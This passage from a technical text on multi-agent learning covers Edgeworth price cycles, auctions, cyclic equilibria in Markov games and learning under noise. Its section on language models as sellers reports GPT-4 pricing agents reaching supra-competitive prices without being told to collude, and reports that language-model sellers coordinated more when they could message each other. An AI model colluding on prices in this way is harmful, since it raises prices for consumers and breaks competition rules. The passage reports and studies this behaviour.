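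When the rival charges £4, matching that price earns £4,000 a turn and undercutting it by £1 earns £9,000. At £3 the figures are £4,500 and £8,000, and at £2 they are £4,000 and £5,000. At £1, undercutting earns nothing. A seller that looks ahead may then jump to a high price so that the rival raises its price too and undercutting becomes profitable again.

| Turn | Move | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
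|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A jumps to £4 | £4 | £1 | 0 | £5,000 |
| 2 | B moves to £3 | £4 | £3 | 0 | £9,000 |
| 3 | A moves to £2 | £2 | £3 | £8,000 | 0 |
| 4 | B moves to £1 | £2 | £1 | 0 | £5,000 |

Seller A then jumps to £4 again. Economists call this pattern an *Edgeworth cycle*. Seller A averages £2,000 a turn. Seller B averages £4,750, which is more than the £4,500 each would earn if both always charged the monopoly price of £3. Seller B benefits because seller A bears the cost of raising the price.

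Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, ran Q-learners in this market with prices rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each seller saw only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs reached an equilibrium with a fixed price and profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of them, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one of those sellers to cut its price, that seller lost more in the resulting price war than it had gained from the cut.

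With 25 possible prices, almost no runs reached an equilibrium, and the sellers mostly followed Edgeworth cycles. Smaller price steps make undercutting more tempting, because a seller can win the whole market with a tiny price cut. In each run, the same seller always raised the price again and earned less than its rival. In the classic theory of these cycles, the sellers randomise over who makes the costly price increase, but Q-learners settle on fixed actions and cannot learn to randomise. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark.

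A seller in this market can punish its rival without remembering earlier rounds, because the rival's last price is still in force when the seller sets its own. Klein notes that collusion would be impossible here if sellers had to set prices at the same time and could not respond to past prices.

Similar cycles occur in petrol markets. Klein cites a 2020 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. When two competing stations had both adopted pricing algorithms, their margins rose by 28% on average. The increase was gradual, as one would expect if the algorithms were learning. However, the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used an algorithm, and they did not know which algorithms the stations used.

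### First-price and second-price auctions

Buyers compete in an auction, so collusion among them means low bids. In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz compared how Q-learning bidders behaved in two common formats. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a *first-price* auction and the second-highest bid in a *second-price* auction. Bidders in first-price auctions often settled on bids far below what the item was worth to them, while those in second-price auctions did not.

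For example, suppose an advertising slot is worth 100 to each of two bidders, bids must be multiples of 5, and one bidder bids 20.

| Own bid | 20 (tie) | 25 | 60 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: average profit | 40 | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| Second-price: average profit | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the first-price auction, the most profitable way to beat a low bid is to bid one step higher, so bidders can return to low bids together after a period of experimentation. In the second-price auction, a bid of 95 earns as much as a bid of 25 against a rival who bids low, and it also wins when the rival experiments with higher bids. The estimated payoffs of high bids therefore rise above those of low bids, and once one bidder bids high, the other gains nothing by bidding low.

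Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price bidders compete more when the auctioneer tells them the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose both bidders have settled at 20. A bidder may have last tried 25 when its rival was bidding 90, so its estimate of what 25 earns is still low. If the auctioneer reveals the rival's bid, the bidder can calculate that 25 would have earned 75, so it has a reason to raise its bid. This works like the extra updates in Asker and colleagues' pricing study. The feedback helps only if the algorithm uses it to revise its estimates for bids it did not make.

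### Automated bidders with spending targets

In a second-price auction, a bidder that wants to maximise profit can never do better than to bid its true value. Online advertisers often use software designed instead to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. Such an *autobidder* sets each bid by multiplying the value by the same number, which it raises when it has money to spare and lowers when it overspends.

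Truthful bidding is then no longer best. Suppose one slot is worth 10 to the advertiser and the highest rival bid is 4, while a second slot is worth 6 and the highest rival bid is 8. Truthful bids win only the first slot. With a multiplier of 1.5, the autobidder wins both, getting a total value of 16 for a price of 12. It loses money on the second slot but still meets its spending target.

Each autobidder's bids also affect what others pay, so one bidder's adjustment can lead others to adjust. Renato Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2024 that systems of autobidders can have two stable outcomes, cycle, or combine rhythms in a pattern that never exactly repeats. Which of these happens depends on who competes with whom.

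A simplified calculation shows how the pattern of competition matters. Let $x_i$ be the difference between bidder $i$'s log multiplier and its resting value. A higher multiplier leaves a bidder with less money to spare, which pulls it back with strength $a$. It also raises the price for the next bidder, which lowers that bidder's multiplier with strength $b$. Near the resting point,

$$\dot x_i = -a\,x_i - b\,x_{i-1}.$$

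With two bidders, the resting point becomes unstable when $b > a$. One multiplier then rises while the other falls, and the starting point determines which one rises. With three bidders in a ring, the resting point becomes unstable when $b > 2a$, and the multipliers rise and fall in turn. This resembles Jordan's game, in which an odd number of players in a ring cannot all be satisfied at once.

### Language models as sellers

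Language models can reach high prices without the long training that Q-learners need. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices in a duopoly like that of Calvano and colleagues. In each round, each agent received the market history and its own notes from earlier rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, although the agents were not told to collude.

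Small differences in the prompt affected prices. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it also reminded the agent that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The agents often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written plans. In auctions between language models, bids were also below the competitive level.

In a 2025 study of simulated trading markets, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that language-model sellers coordinated more when they could message each other, and that some models coordinated more readily than others. In both groups' experiments, the models' parameters stayed fixed, and the agents adapted only through the history and notes in their prompts. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompts, and they do not show what prices the agents would reach if firms trained them on their own profits.

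## Actions that change the situation later

In most of the pricing games, the last round's prices mattered only because the sellers chose to respond to them. But actions often change the world itself, as when boats deplete a fishery or trucks wear out a road. In Markov games like these, an agent has to learn what each state is worth, which depends on what all the agents will do once they reach it.

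D'Andrea and Light give an example with a conflict that doesn't show in the immediate rewards. Two players share a project that is either idle or running, and each earns 1 a round while it runs. Investing reduces a player's reward by ½. When the project is idle, each investment adds ⅓ to the probability that it runs next round. When it is running, it keeps running with probability ¾ whatever the players do. The discount factor is 0.8.

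Investing always lowers the current reward, so a learner that ignores the future never invests. Investing in the idle project also adds

$$\gamma \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \big(V(\text{running}) - V(\text{idle})\big)$$

to future reward, where $V$ is the value of a state to that player. This comes to 0.67 if the other player never invests, which is more than the cost, but only 0.40 if the other always invests, because the project will soon run anyway. The balance tips when the other invests half the time. The players therefore have the same best replies as the robots in the door game.

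### A game without a fixed pure solution

In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) found a game with only two states in which no pure choice of actions is stable. Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. Whoever moves can keep the turn or pass it to the other player.

| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
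| State 1: player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1: player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2: player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2: player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is ¾, so a reward of 1 in every round is worth 4. A *stationary* policy uses the same action probabilities whenever a state recurs, and a *deterministic* one picks a single action in each state. The best replies among deterministic stationary policies run in a circle:

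- If player 2 keeps, player 1 prefers to send. This pays 3 a round from the next round on, which is worth 9, while keeping is worth 4.
- If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send too. The turn comes straight back with a reward of 3, so sending is worth 5.14 and keeping 4.
- If player 2 sends, player 1 prefers to keep, because sending earns nothing and keeping is worth 4.
- If player 1 keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, because after sending it would never earn anything again.

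The only stationary equilibrium is mixed, with player 1 sending with probability ⅔ and player 2 with probability 5/12. The players never move at the same time and can see everything that has happened, so they are not randomising to stop the opponent from guessing a simultaneous move, as they would in matching pennies.

### What action values leave out

Q-learning and related methods derive a policy from action values. At the mixed equilibrium, these are as follows.

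| | Mover keeps | Mover sends |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's value in state 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1's value in state 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Player 2's value in state 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2's value in state 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each player is indifferent between keeping and sending in the state where it moves, so it can't work out from its own values how often to send. Knowing the other player's values as well is not enough. If player 2 gets ¼ instead of nothing both when player 1 keeps and when player 2 sends, all eight values in the table stay the same, but player 1 sends with probability ½ instead of ⅔ at the new equilibrium. A learner that knew only the table could not tell the two games apart.

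Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has such a twin. The missing information is the value of the state itself. State 1 is worth 5⅓ to player 2 in the original game and 5 in the altered one. They note that storing state values along with action values might solve the problem, but they do not pursue this.

### Cyclic equilibria

The researchers then studied *value iteration*, which applies the Q-learning correction to every state and action at once, using known rewards and transitions. Multi-agent versions treat the current action values in each state as the payoffs of a one-round game, solve that game, and use the result to update the values. In a turn-taking game, most of these versions let the player whose turn it is take its best action.

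With all values starting at zero, this procedure never settles in the game above. After six updates, it starts repeating a sequence of five policy pairs. Value iteration works backwards from the future, so the players would carry out the pairs in reverse order, repeating the following five rounds.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 2 keeps | 2 keeps | 2 keeps | 2 sends | 1 sends |
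| Player 1's reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2's reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Neither player gains by departing from this schedule. Player 2 sends in round 4 because player 1 will return the turn at once, which pays player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 returns it because player 2 will then keep it for three rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues call such a schedule a *cyclic equilibrium*. It is a list of stationary policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$ that the players use in rotation, such that no player gains by deviating at any stage. The action values at stage $j$ use the state values of the stage that follows:

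$$Q_i^{\,j}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^{\,j+1}(s').$$

After stage $k$, the schedule returns to stage 1. In this example, both players get more reward from cycling than from the mixed equilibrium. Player 1 averages 1.8 per round instead of about 1.21, and player 2 averages 1.2 instead of about 1.13.

The cycle can be very long if the players are patient. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in slides also titled *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, describe a game in which players A and B take turns choosing whether to quit or pass. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. The cycle has 4 stages at a discount factor of ⅔, 8 at 0.9 and 693,149 at 0.999999. In the longest of these cycles, both players' policies are to pass in all but three stages, so an observer could conclude that they had settled on passing.

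Zinkevich and colleagues also tested value iteration on random games with a discount factor of ¾. In turn-taking games, it reached either a fixed policy or a cycle of at most 100 stages 99.99% of the time. Of the games where it did not reach a fixed policy, 48% had no deterministic equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration did not find. They also tested several versions on games where players moved simultaneously, with ten states and three actions each. In 26% of these games, no version reached a fixed policy, but one version reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of them.

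These results concern planning with a known model. To carry out a cyclic equilibrium, the agents need a shared clock that tracks the current stage, and agents that learn separately from their own rewards do not normally have one.

Policy-gradient learners adjust their action probabilities directly, but they do not settle at the mixed equilibrium of the two-state game either. Near that equilibrium, sending becomes less attractive to player 1 when player 2 sends more often, and more attractive to player 2 when player 1 sends more often. A small change in a player's own probability of sending does not change how sending compares with not sending for that player. These incentives have the same structure as matching pennies, and play near the equilibrium behaves as it does in that game.

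Some games lack even a mixed stationary equilibrium. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) examines a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic. The players in this game care about their long-run average reward. When players instead discount future rewards, a stationary equilibrium always exists in games with finitely many states and actions.

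### Several controllers for one system

Many physical systems have states and actions that vary continuously, such as a vehicle's position and the force on its wheels. The standard model is a *linear-quadratic game*. If $z_t$ lists the state variables and $u_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s control, the state moves by

$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + \sum_i B_i u_{i,t},$$

and each player tries to minimise its own total cost,

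$$f_i = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \big(z_t^\top Q_i z_t + u_{i,t}^\top R_i u_{i,t}\big).$$

The matrices $Q_i$ and $R_i$ (not action values or rewards here) set player $i$'s penalties for deviations of the state $z_t$ from zero and for using its control $u_{i,t}$. Two heating controllers in one building fit this model if each tries to keep a different room close to its target temperature. Each player uses a linear rule $u_{i,t} = -K_i z_t$ and adjusts $K_i$ by policy gradient.

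With a single controller, policy gradient is guaranteed to converge to the best rule. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) shows that this guarantee disappears with several controllers. The paper proves that every point where all the players' gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. The learners can therefore come to rest only at an equilibrium, but that equilibrium may repel them.

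The players' gradients, stacked together, form the combined update, and the update's matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium determines how play moves nearby. If some of the matrix's eigenvalues have positive real parts and the rest have negative ones, the equilibrium is a *saddle*, which attracts play in some directions and repels it in others. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that players who start at random points near a saddle almost surely fail to converge to it, however small their steps.

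A smaller example shows how players can move away from an equilibrium even though each one's choice there is its best reply to the other's. Suppose player 1 chooses $x$ to minimise $\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy$ and player 2 chooses $y$ to minimise $\tfrac12y^2 + 2xy$. At $x = y = 0$, neither gains by changing alone. But at $x = 0.1$ and $y = -0.1$, the slope of player 1's loss in $x$ is $x + 2y = -0.1$, so player 1 raises $x$, and player 2 likewise lowers $y$. Each change gives the other player more reason to keep moving away from 0.

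To see how common saddles are, Mazumdar and colleagues sampled two-player games with two state variables and one control per player. They drew 1,000 random matrices $A$ for each setting of the other parameters. The share of games with a saddle at the equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25%. They report at least 5% in every setting where player 2's control did not directly affect the first state variable, but 0% when they varied that effect around zero at one setting of the costs. These two groups of settings overlap where the effect is zero, so the exact frequencies should be treated with some caution.

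They then ran policy gradient in two of the games with saddles, starting near the equilibrium. In both games, the players moved away from it and reached a limit cycle, and different starting points led to the same cycle. Unlike in matching pennies, the players' average strategies did not approach the equilibrium. A three-player game also produced a limit cycle.

Such a cycle is impossible for small steps down the slope of a single function, because the function would have to keep falling along the whole loop and yet return to its starting value. Each controller descends its own cost, and the combined update is the gradient of one common function only if the players' cross-effects match:

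$$\frac{\partial^2 f_1}{\partial K_1\, \partial K_2} = \frac{\partial^2 f_2}{\partial K_1\, \partial K_2}.$$

When the effects match, the matrix of derivatives is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues. In the example with $x$ and $y$, both effects equal 2, so play moves away from the equilibrium without circling. One of the two games with limit cycles has the complex pair $-0.01 \pm 0.08i$, which rules out a common function. Because the real part is negative, play spirals away from the equilibrium under gradient descent.

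Zero-sum linear-quadratic games cannot have a saddle of this kind at equilibrium, so policy gradient converges to it from nearby starting points. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) reports that Ben Hambly, Renyuan Xu and Huining Yang also proved convergence from any starting point for *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each step, in general-sum games of fixed length. Their proof requires enough random noise in the system's motion.

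### Games that change with the calendar

An environment can also change without any action by the players, for example with the seasons. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies zero-sum games whose payoffs repeat after a fixed period $T$ and whose interior equilibrium stays the same. The players use continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader rules, such as the replicator dynamic.

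Play remains recurrent in these games, and in networks of them, because the conserved quantity stays constant and volume is preserved at every moment. In one simulation, the strategies of 64 players set the colours of an 8-by-8 image, and a close copy of the original image reappeared after 6,226 steps.

Average strategies, by contrast, may no longer approach the equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, the payoffs of matching pennies are multiplied by $\sin(2\pi t/T)$. This multiplier is negative in the second half of each period, so the players swap roles and retrace their path. If $T = 1$ and play starts at $(0.6, 0.5)$, the players cover only about 18 degrees of their loop before turning back. Player 1's average probability of showing heads is about 59.8%, however long the game lasts, while the equilibrium probability is 50%.

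Average payoffs are more robust. Fiez and colleagues prove that in two-player games these payoffs still converge to the equilibrium payoff, averaged over one period. In the example, the equilibrium payoff is always zero, so checking the players' long-run earnings would not reveal that their strategies are off equilibrium.

Recurrence requires both repeating payoffs and a fixed equilibrium. If the stakes shrink in proportion to $1/t^2$, gradient learners travel only a limited distance and stop at a point that need not be the equilibrium. This looks like convergence, but the players stopped only because the stakes shrank. In simulations that alternated between two versions of matching pennies with different equilibria, play did not return to its starting point.

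A game that changes in response to the players can be easier to analyse than one that changes on a fixed schedule. Fiez and colleagues cite work on zero-sum games whose payoffs evolve against the current players. Treating the changing game as an additional player turns the system into an ordinary network of zero-sum games, in which play is recurrent and average strategies converge.

### Patience and the risk of collapse

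In a public good that may collapse, the players' own actions change the situation. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies how cooperation depends on the speed of collapse and recovery, the severity of collapse, the number of actors and how much they value the future. The agents learn by an actor–critic rule, which the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020) describes as similar to the replicator dynamic.

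The discount factor at which cooperation becomes stable depends on these other quantities. Suppose defecting gains a player $g$ now and raises the probability of collapse by $\delta$. While everyone cooperates, each player earns $L$ more a round than it would after a collapse, and a collapsed system recovers with probability $r$ a round. A collapse then costs each player $L/(1-\gamma(1-r))$ in total. Defecting doesn't pay if $\gamma\delta$ times this cost is at least $g$, which gives

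$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{g}{\delta L + (1-r)\,g}.$$

In a two-player example, each player either contributes 5 to a pot (cooperates) or keeps it (defects). The pot grows by a fifth, and the players divide it equally. Each earns 1 a round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Whatever the other does, a player earns 2 more that round by defecting. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the probability of collapse. After a collapse, both players lose 5 a round until the system recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening each round.

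At discount factors below about 0.78, defection is the only equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.78 and 0.96, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so where learners end up depends on where they start. Above 0.96, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Barfuss and colleagues call these three situations a tragedy, a coordination problem and a comedy.

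| | Cooperation is stable above | Defection is unstable above |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, slow recovery (1%) | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Ten players, slow recovery (1%) | 0.98 | never |
| Two players, fast recovery (50%) | never | never |

The second row divides the same total collapse risk among ten players. Each player then has less influence on whether the system collapses, and defecting gains 4.4 instead of 2 because a contributor gets back a smaller share of its own contribution. The last row shows that no amount of patience produces cooperation if the damage is too brief to outweigh the gain from defecting.

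Patience had the opposite effect in the games Gathering and Wolfpack, where agents that gave more weight to later rewards defected more. In Gathering, an agent that fires its beam benefits only later, while its rival is out of the game. Whether patience helps a group therefore depends on whether defection later harms or benefits the defector.

### Where learning is known to settle

Value iteration reaches a stationary equilibrium in zero-sum Markov games and in games where all players share one reward. For independent policy-gradient learners, the main safe class is the *Markov potential game*, which has an exact potential $\Phi$ for the players' long-term values instead of their one-round payoffs. If player $i$ alone changes its policy, then

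$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; s) - V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}; s) = \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}; s) - \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}; s).$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates that in finite games of this class, any policy profile that maximises $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium is deterministic. The two-state turn-taking game has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot belong to this class. But only one player has a choice in each of its states, so each state on its own is a potential game. Checking the rewards state by state can therefore miss a conflict that arises from the transitions.

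The state-by-state check is enough when actions do not affect which state comes next, as when the state is the weather. Most of the problems in this section do not meet that condition. Another sufficient condition is that rewards are separable and transitions do not depend on the current state.

In this class, independent policy gradient provably gets within $\epsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, if the agents know their exact gradients. *High-Probability Nash Regret* lists extensions to long-run average rewards and to policies with constraints. Learners can still reach a poor equilibrium, as in the climbing game.

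Researchers have recently tried to widen the class. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) considers environments whose rewards and transitions shift in response to the policies in use, and *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) considers players who cannot fully observe the state. In a *Markov α-potential game*, the two sides of the defining equation may differ by up to $\alpha$. Every finite Markov game meets this definition for a large enough $\alpha$, so the definition is useful only when $\alpha$ is small. When the turn-taking game starts from state 1, the players' gains around the loop of four policy pairs add up to about 9.9, whereas an exact potential would require zero. Each gain can differ from the change in $\Phi$ by at most $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be at least 2.4, which is more than half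 of what player 1 earns by always keeping.

Other results limit what one can expect outside these classes. D'Andrea and Light cite a 2023 proof by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. This holds even with two players who take turns. In 2026, Gabriele Farina and colleagues extended the result to games in which one player controls all the transitions.

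Guarantees can be easier to obtain for very large groups. D'Andrea and Light show that if the next state depends smoothly on the combined actions of $N$ players, each with an influence of order $1/N$, the action frequencies in each state approach an approximate equilibrium of this kind. Under suitable conditions on how the agents learn, the error is also of order $1/N$ at a fixed discount factor. Their examples are traffic routing and shared natural resources. Like their general result, this one covers the whole record of play, not play on a given day.

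## Hidden information and random noise

The players in the previous section's turn-taking games always knew which state they were in, but many real agents don't. For example, a delivery robot may not know whether the next corridor is blocked. Real agents also learn from a limited sample of rewards, so each update depends partly on chance. Both problems can make learning less stable, though incomplete information about the state can also make it more stable.

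### Learning equations for agents with a poor view

In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Dynamics with Irreducible Environmental Uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) study Q-learners that treat whatever they observe as the true state. They remove sampling noise from the learning equations by assuming that agents collect unlimited experience between updates while all strategies stay fixed.

1. From the current strategies, calculate how often each state $s$ occurs, $P(s)$.
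2. Use Bayes' rule to find how likely each state is when agent $i$ observes $o$:

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

3. Average over these states and the other agents' actions to get the reward $\bar r_i(o,a)$ of each action and the value $\bar v_i(o,a)$ of the best action at the next observation.
4. Update the probability of each action after each observation:

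$$x_i'(o,a) \propto x_i(o,a)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\alpha\beta\left[(1-\gamma)\,\bar r_i(o,a) + \gamma\,\bar v_i(o,a)\right]}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\beta$ the intensity of choice. The update has the same form as experience-weighted attraction in the random games. Bayes' rule appears because the agents' experience after an observation contains each state in these proportions, though the agents don't apply the rule themselves.

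The proportions depend on the strategies, so the same observation can mean different things as the agents learn. Barfuss and Mann tested the equations in three tasks with one agent and two games with two agents.

### Cycles caused by poor observation

In the simplest task, one agent moves between two places. Each round it goes left or right, earning 1 if it reaches the other place and losing 1 if it stays where it is. With perfect observation, it quickly learns to change places every round.

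Now suppose the agent perceives its position correctly only 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If it goes left with probability $p$, it is on the left a share $p$ of the time. Going left then earns $1-2p$ on average and going right earns $2p-1$, so the better action is always the one it uses less. The update becomes

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - a\left(p-\tfrac12\right), \qquad a = 4\alpha\beta(1-\gamma).$$

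This is the same equation as for forgetful drivers on two identical roads, and the agent overshoots for the same reason. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Barfuss and Mann used, it settles only if $a$ is below 7.96. Their more exploratory agent had $a = 1.6$ and learned to choose at random, which earns 0 on average, the best it can do without memory. Their less exploratory agent had $a = 16$ and entered a limit cycle. It went left about 98% of the time after one update and 2% after the next, so it almost always stayed where it was and earned close to −1, the lowest possible reward.

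The cycle depends on assuming that the agent has unlimited experience between updates. The agent earns 1 in the round when its new strategy moves it across, but that one round has no weight in an infinitely long sample. The cycle also disappears with slightly better information. At 51% accuracy, the less exploratory agent settled on a strategy with a small positive reward. When it could remember its last action, it learned within two updates to alternate, which earns 1 every round even if its observations are useless.

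Poor observation can also make several agents cycle, as an extension of Jordan's game shows. Each round is red or blue with equal probability, and three agents in a ring each choose red or blue. An agent earns 1 for choosing differently from the next agent, as in Jordan's game, and another 2 for matching the round's colour. All three see the same sensor, which shows the round's colour correctly with probability $q$.

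When the sensor shows red, choosing red raises an agent's average colour bonus by $4q-2$. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s probability of choosing red and $z_i$ is its log-odds, smooth Q-learning with exploration rate $T$ gives

$$\dot z_i = 4q - 1 - 2x_{i+1} - T z_i.$$

When the sensor is perfect, each agent does best by following it, whatever the others do. The agents settle on the colour it shows and earn almost 6 in total. When the sensor is useless ($q = ½$), each agent's colour bonus averages 1 whatever the agent does, so the agents can learn only from the conflicting rewards in Jordan's game.

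At the resting point, all three agents choose red with the same probability $x$, and small disturbances grow if $x(1-x)$ exceeds $T$. At $T = 0.1$, this happens when the sensor's accuracy is below about 74.5%. Each agent's payoff depends on only one other agent's action, so the theorem for such rings rules out chaos, and play approaches a limit cycle from almost every start. With a useless sensor, the agents earn at most 5 in total.

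### When seeing less helps

Agents that cannot tell two states apart learn from the average of the games played in those states. In the colour example, averaging removes the incentive that kept play stable, but in other games it removes the source of conflict.

One of Barfuss and Mann's two-agent tests is a penalty shoot-out. The keeper scores if both agents choose the same side, and the kicker scores otherwise. Whether they swap roles depends only on agent 1's action. Learning was cyclic or chaotic when both agents could see who was the keeper, and still unstable when they misread the roles 25% of the time. When they could not tell the roles apart at all, their rewards quickly settled at zero. Agent 1 came to choose both sides equally often, so each agent spent half its time in each role. Agent 2 therefore lost as keeper whatever it gained as kicker by favouring one side.

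In the other two-agent test, the agents faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt with equal probability, and each could misread which game it was in. A little misreading lowered their rewards, because they sometimes defected in stag hunts that they mistook for prisoner's dilemmas. Beyond a critical level of error, always cooperating became stable. Both agents averaged a reward of 5 when they always cooperated, compared with about 2 or 0 at the other stable outcomes.

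An example with simple payoffs shows where such a threshold comes from. Let the prisoner's dilemma pay 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before. In the stag hunt, both players earn 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other 0. Against a partner that always cooperates, cooperating costs a player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and gains it 4 in the stag hunt. If a player's reading is "prisoner's dilemma" and is correct with probability $q$, cooperating changes its average reward by

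$$-2q + 4(1-q) = 4-6q,$$

which is positive when $q$ is below ⅔. If the players cooperate wherever that is an equilibrium, their average rewards are as follows.

| Who can tell the games apart | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Neither | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Only player 1 | 5.5 | 3 |

Each player does better by seeing clearly, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both see clearly than when neither does. Choosing whether to become informed is therefore another prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Mann found the same kind of inequality when only one agent's view was blurred, and suggest that an authority might have to regulate the information. Mutual defection also stays stable, so blurring does not guarantee cooperation.

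Even a single agent can benefit from a coarser view. In a task about harvesting a renewable resource, Barfuss and Mann merged neighbouring stock levels so that the agent could not tell them apart. Most of these views made learning about 10% faster but lowered the final reward. A few raised the reward by about 1% because they made the agent act as if it were more patient. This is consistent with David Blackwell's theorem that a rational decision maker cannot gain from worse information, because the agent is a learner with a limited discount factor.

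A designer can't assume that settings that work with full observation will also work with partial observation. In a navigation task with 11 positions, an agent that could feel only the walls to its east and west did best with more exploration and less weight on future rewards than an agent with full observation. Its best strategy without memory has to include some randomness, since several positions feel the same. Remembering one more observation or action halved the reward gap between this agent and one with full observation.

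### Slow learning near a threshold

Learning also slowed sharply near the level of error at which the agents in the social dilemma switched to cooperation. Physicists call this *critical slowing down*. In the example with simple payoffs, the incentive to cooperate is $4-6q$, which falls to zero as $q$ approaches ⅔. Under the replicator dynamic, with a partner that always cooperates, a player's probability of cooperating after a "prisoner's dilemma" reading takes about 23 units of time to rise from 1% to 99% at $q = 0.60$, and about 230 at $q = 0.66$.

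Barfuss and Mann saw a similar slowdown in learning in the navigation task when the agent had some memory and the settings were close to those that gave high rewards. They suggest that designers tuning a system could treat slow learning as a sign that better settings are nearby. Slow learning also makes a common test for ending training less reliable, because a program that stops when strategies barely change may stop while they are still moving toward a different outcome.

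### Noise that never dies away

Real learners have limited experience between updates, so some noise remains. A learning rate that shrinks towards zero can average out the noise, but it makes learning very slow, so many designers keep the rate constant. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens under constant noise when each player chooses from a continuous range, such as how much to produce.

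Suppose a single firm loses $x^2/2$ when its output is $x$ units away from the best level. The slope of its profit is $-x$, but each round it measures this slope with a random error $\xi$ that has a standard deviation of 1. With learning rate $\eta$, it adjusts its output by

$$x' = x + \eta(-x + \xi).$$

Without the error, $x$ would converge to zero, but a new error each round keeps it fluctuating. Large deviations are rare because the correction towards zero grows with distance and the typical error does not. The standard deviation of $x$ converges to $\sqrt{\eta/(2-\eta)}$, which is about 0.23 at $\eta = 0.1$. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.01 reduces it to 0.07, but the firm then takes about ten times as long to correct a mistake.

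If the firm starts at $x = 1$ with $\eta = 0.1$ and the errors are normally distributed, it will return to that level or higher infinitely often, but in only about one round in 150,000. It will spend nearly all the time close to the best level.

Lotidis and colleagues prove a similar result for several players under a noisy version of follow-the-regularized-leader. It requires *strong monotonicity*. Let $v(x)$ list the slope of each player's payoff in its own action at the joint action $x$. A game is strongly monotone if there is a number $\mu > 0$ such that, for all joint actions $x$ and $x'$,

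$$\langle v(x') - v(x),\, x' - x\rangle \le -\mu\,|x'-x|^2.$$

In these games, when the players move away from equilibrium, their combined incentives push them back with a strength, measured by $\mu$, that grows at least in proportion to the distance. There is only one equilibrium. Play gets close to it in finite time on average, and if the equilibrium is not on the boundary, play spends most of its time within a distance that grows with the noise and shrinks as $\mu$ rises. In discrete time, this distance also shrinks with the square root of the learning rate.

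Noise can push play far from equilibrium even when each player's own incentives pull it back. In the small game with a saddle from the previous section, player 1 minimised $\tfrac12x^2+2xy$ and player 2 minimised $\tfrac12y^2+2xy$. With a number $c$ between 0 and 1 in place of the 2, the game is strongly monotone with $\mu = 1-c$. In continuous time, noise makes play vary most in the direction where $x$ and $y$ have opposite signs. At $c = 0.9$, the variance in that direction is ten times its value without the interaction. At $c = 1$, nothing pulls play back in that direction, and above 1, play moves away from equilibrium even without noise.

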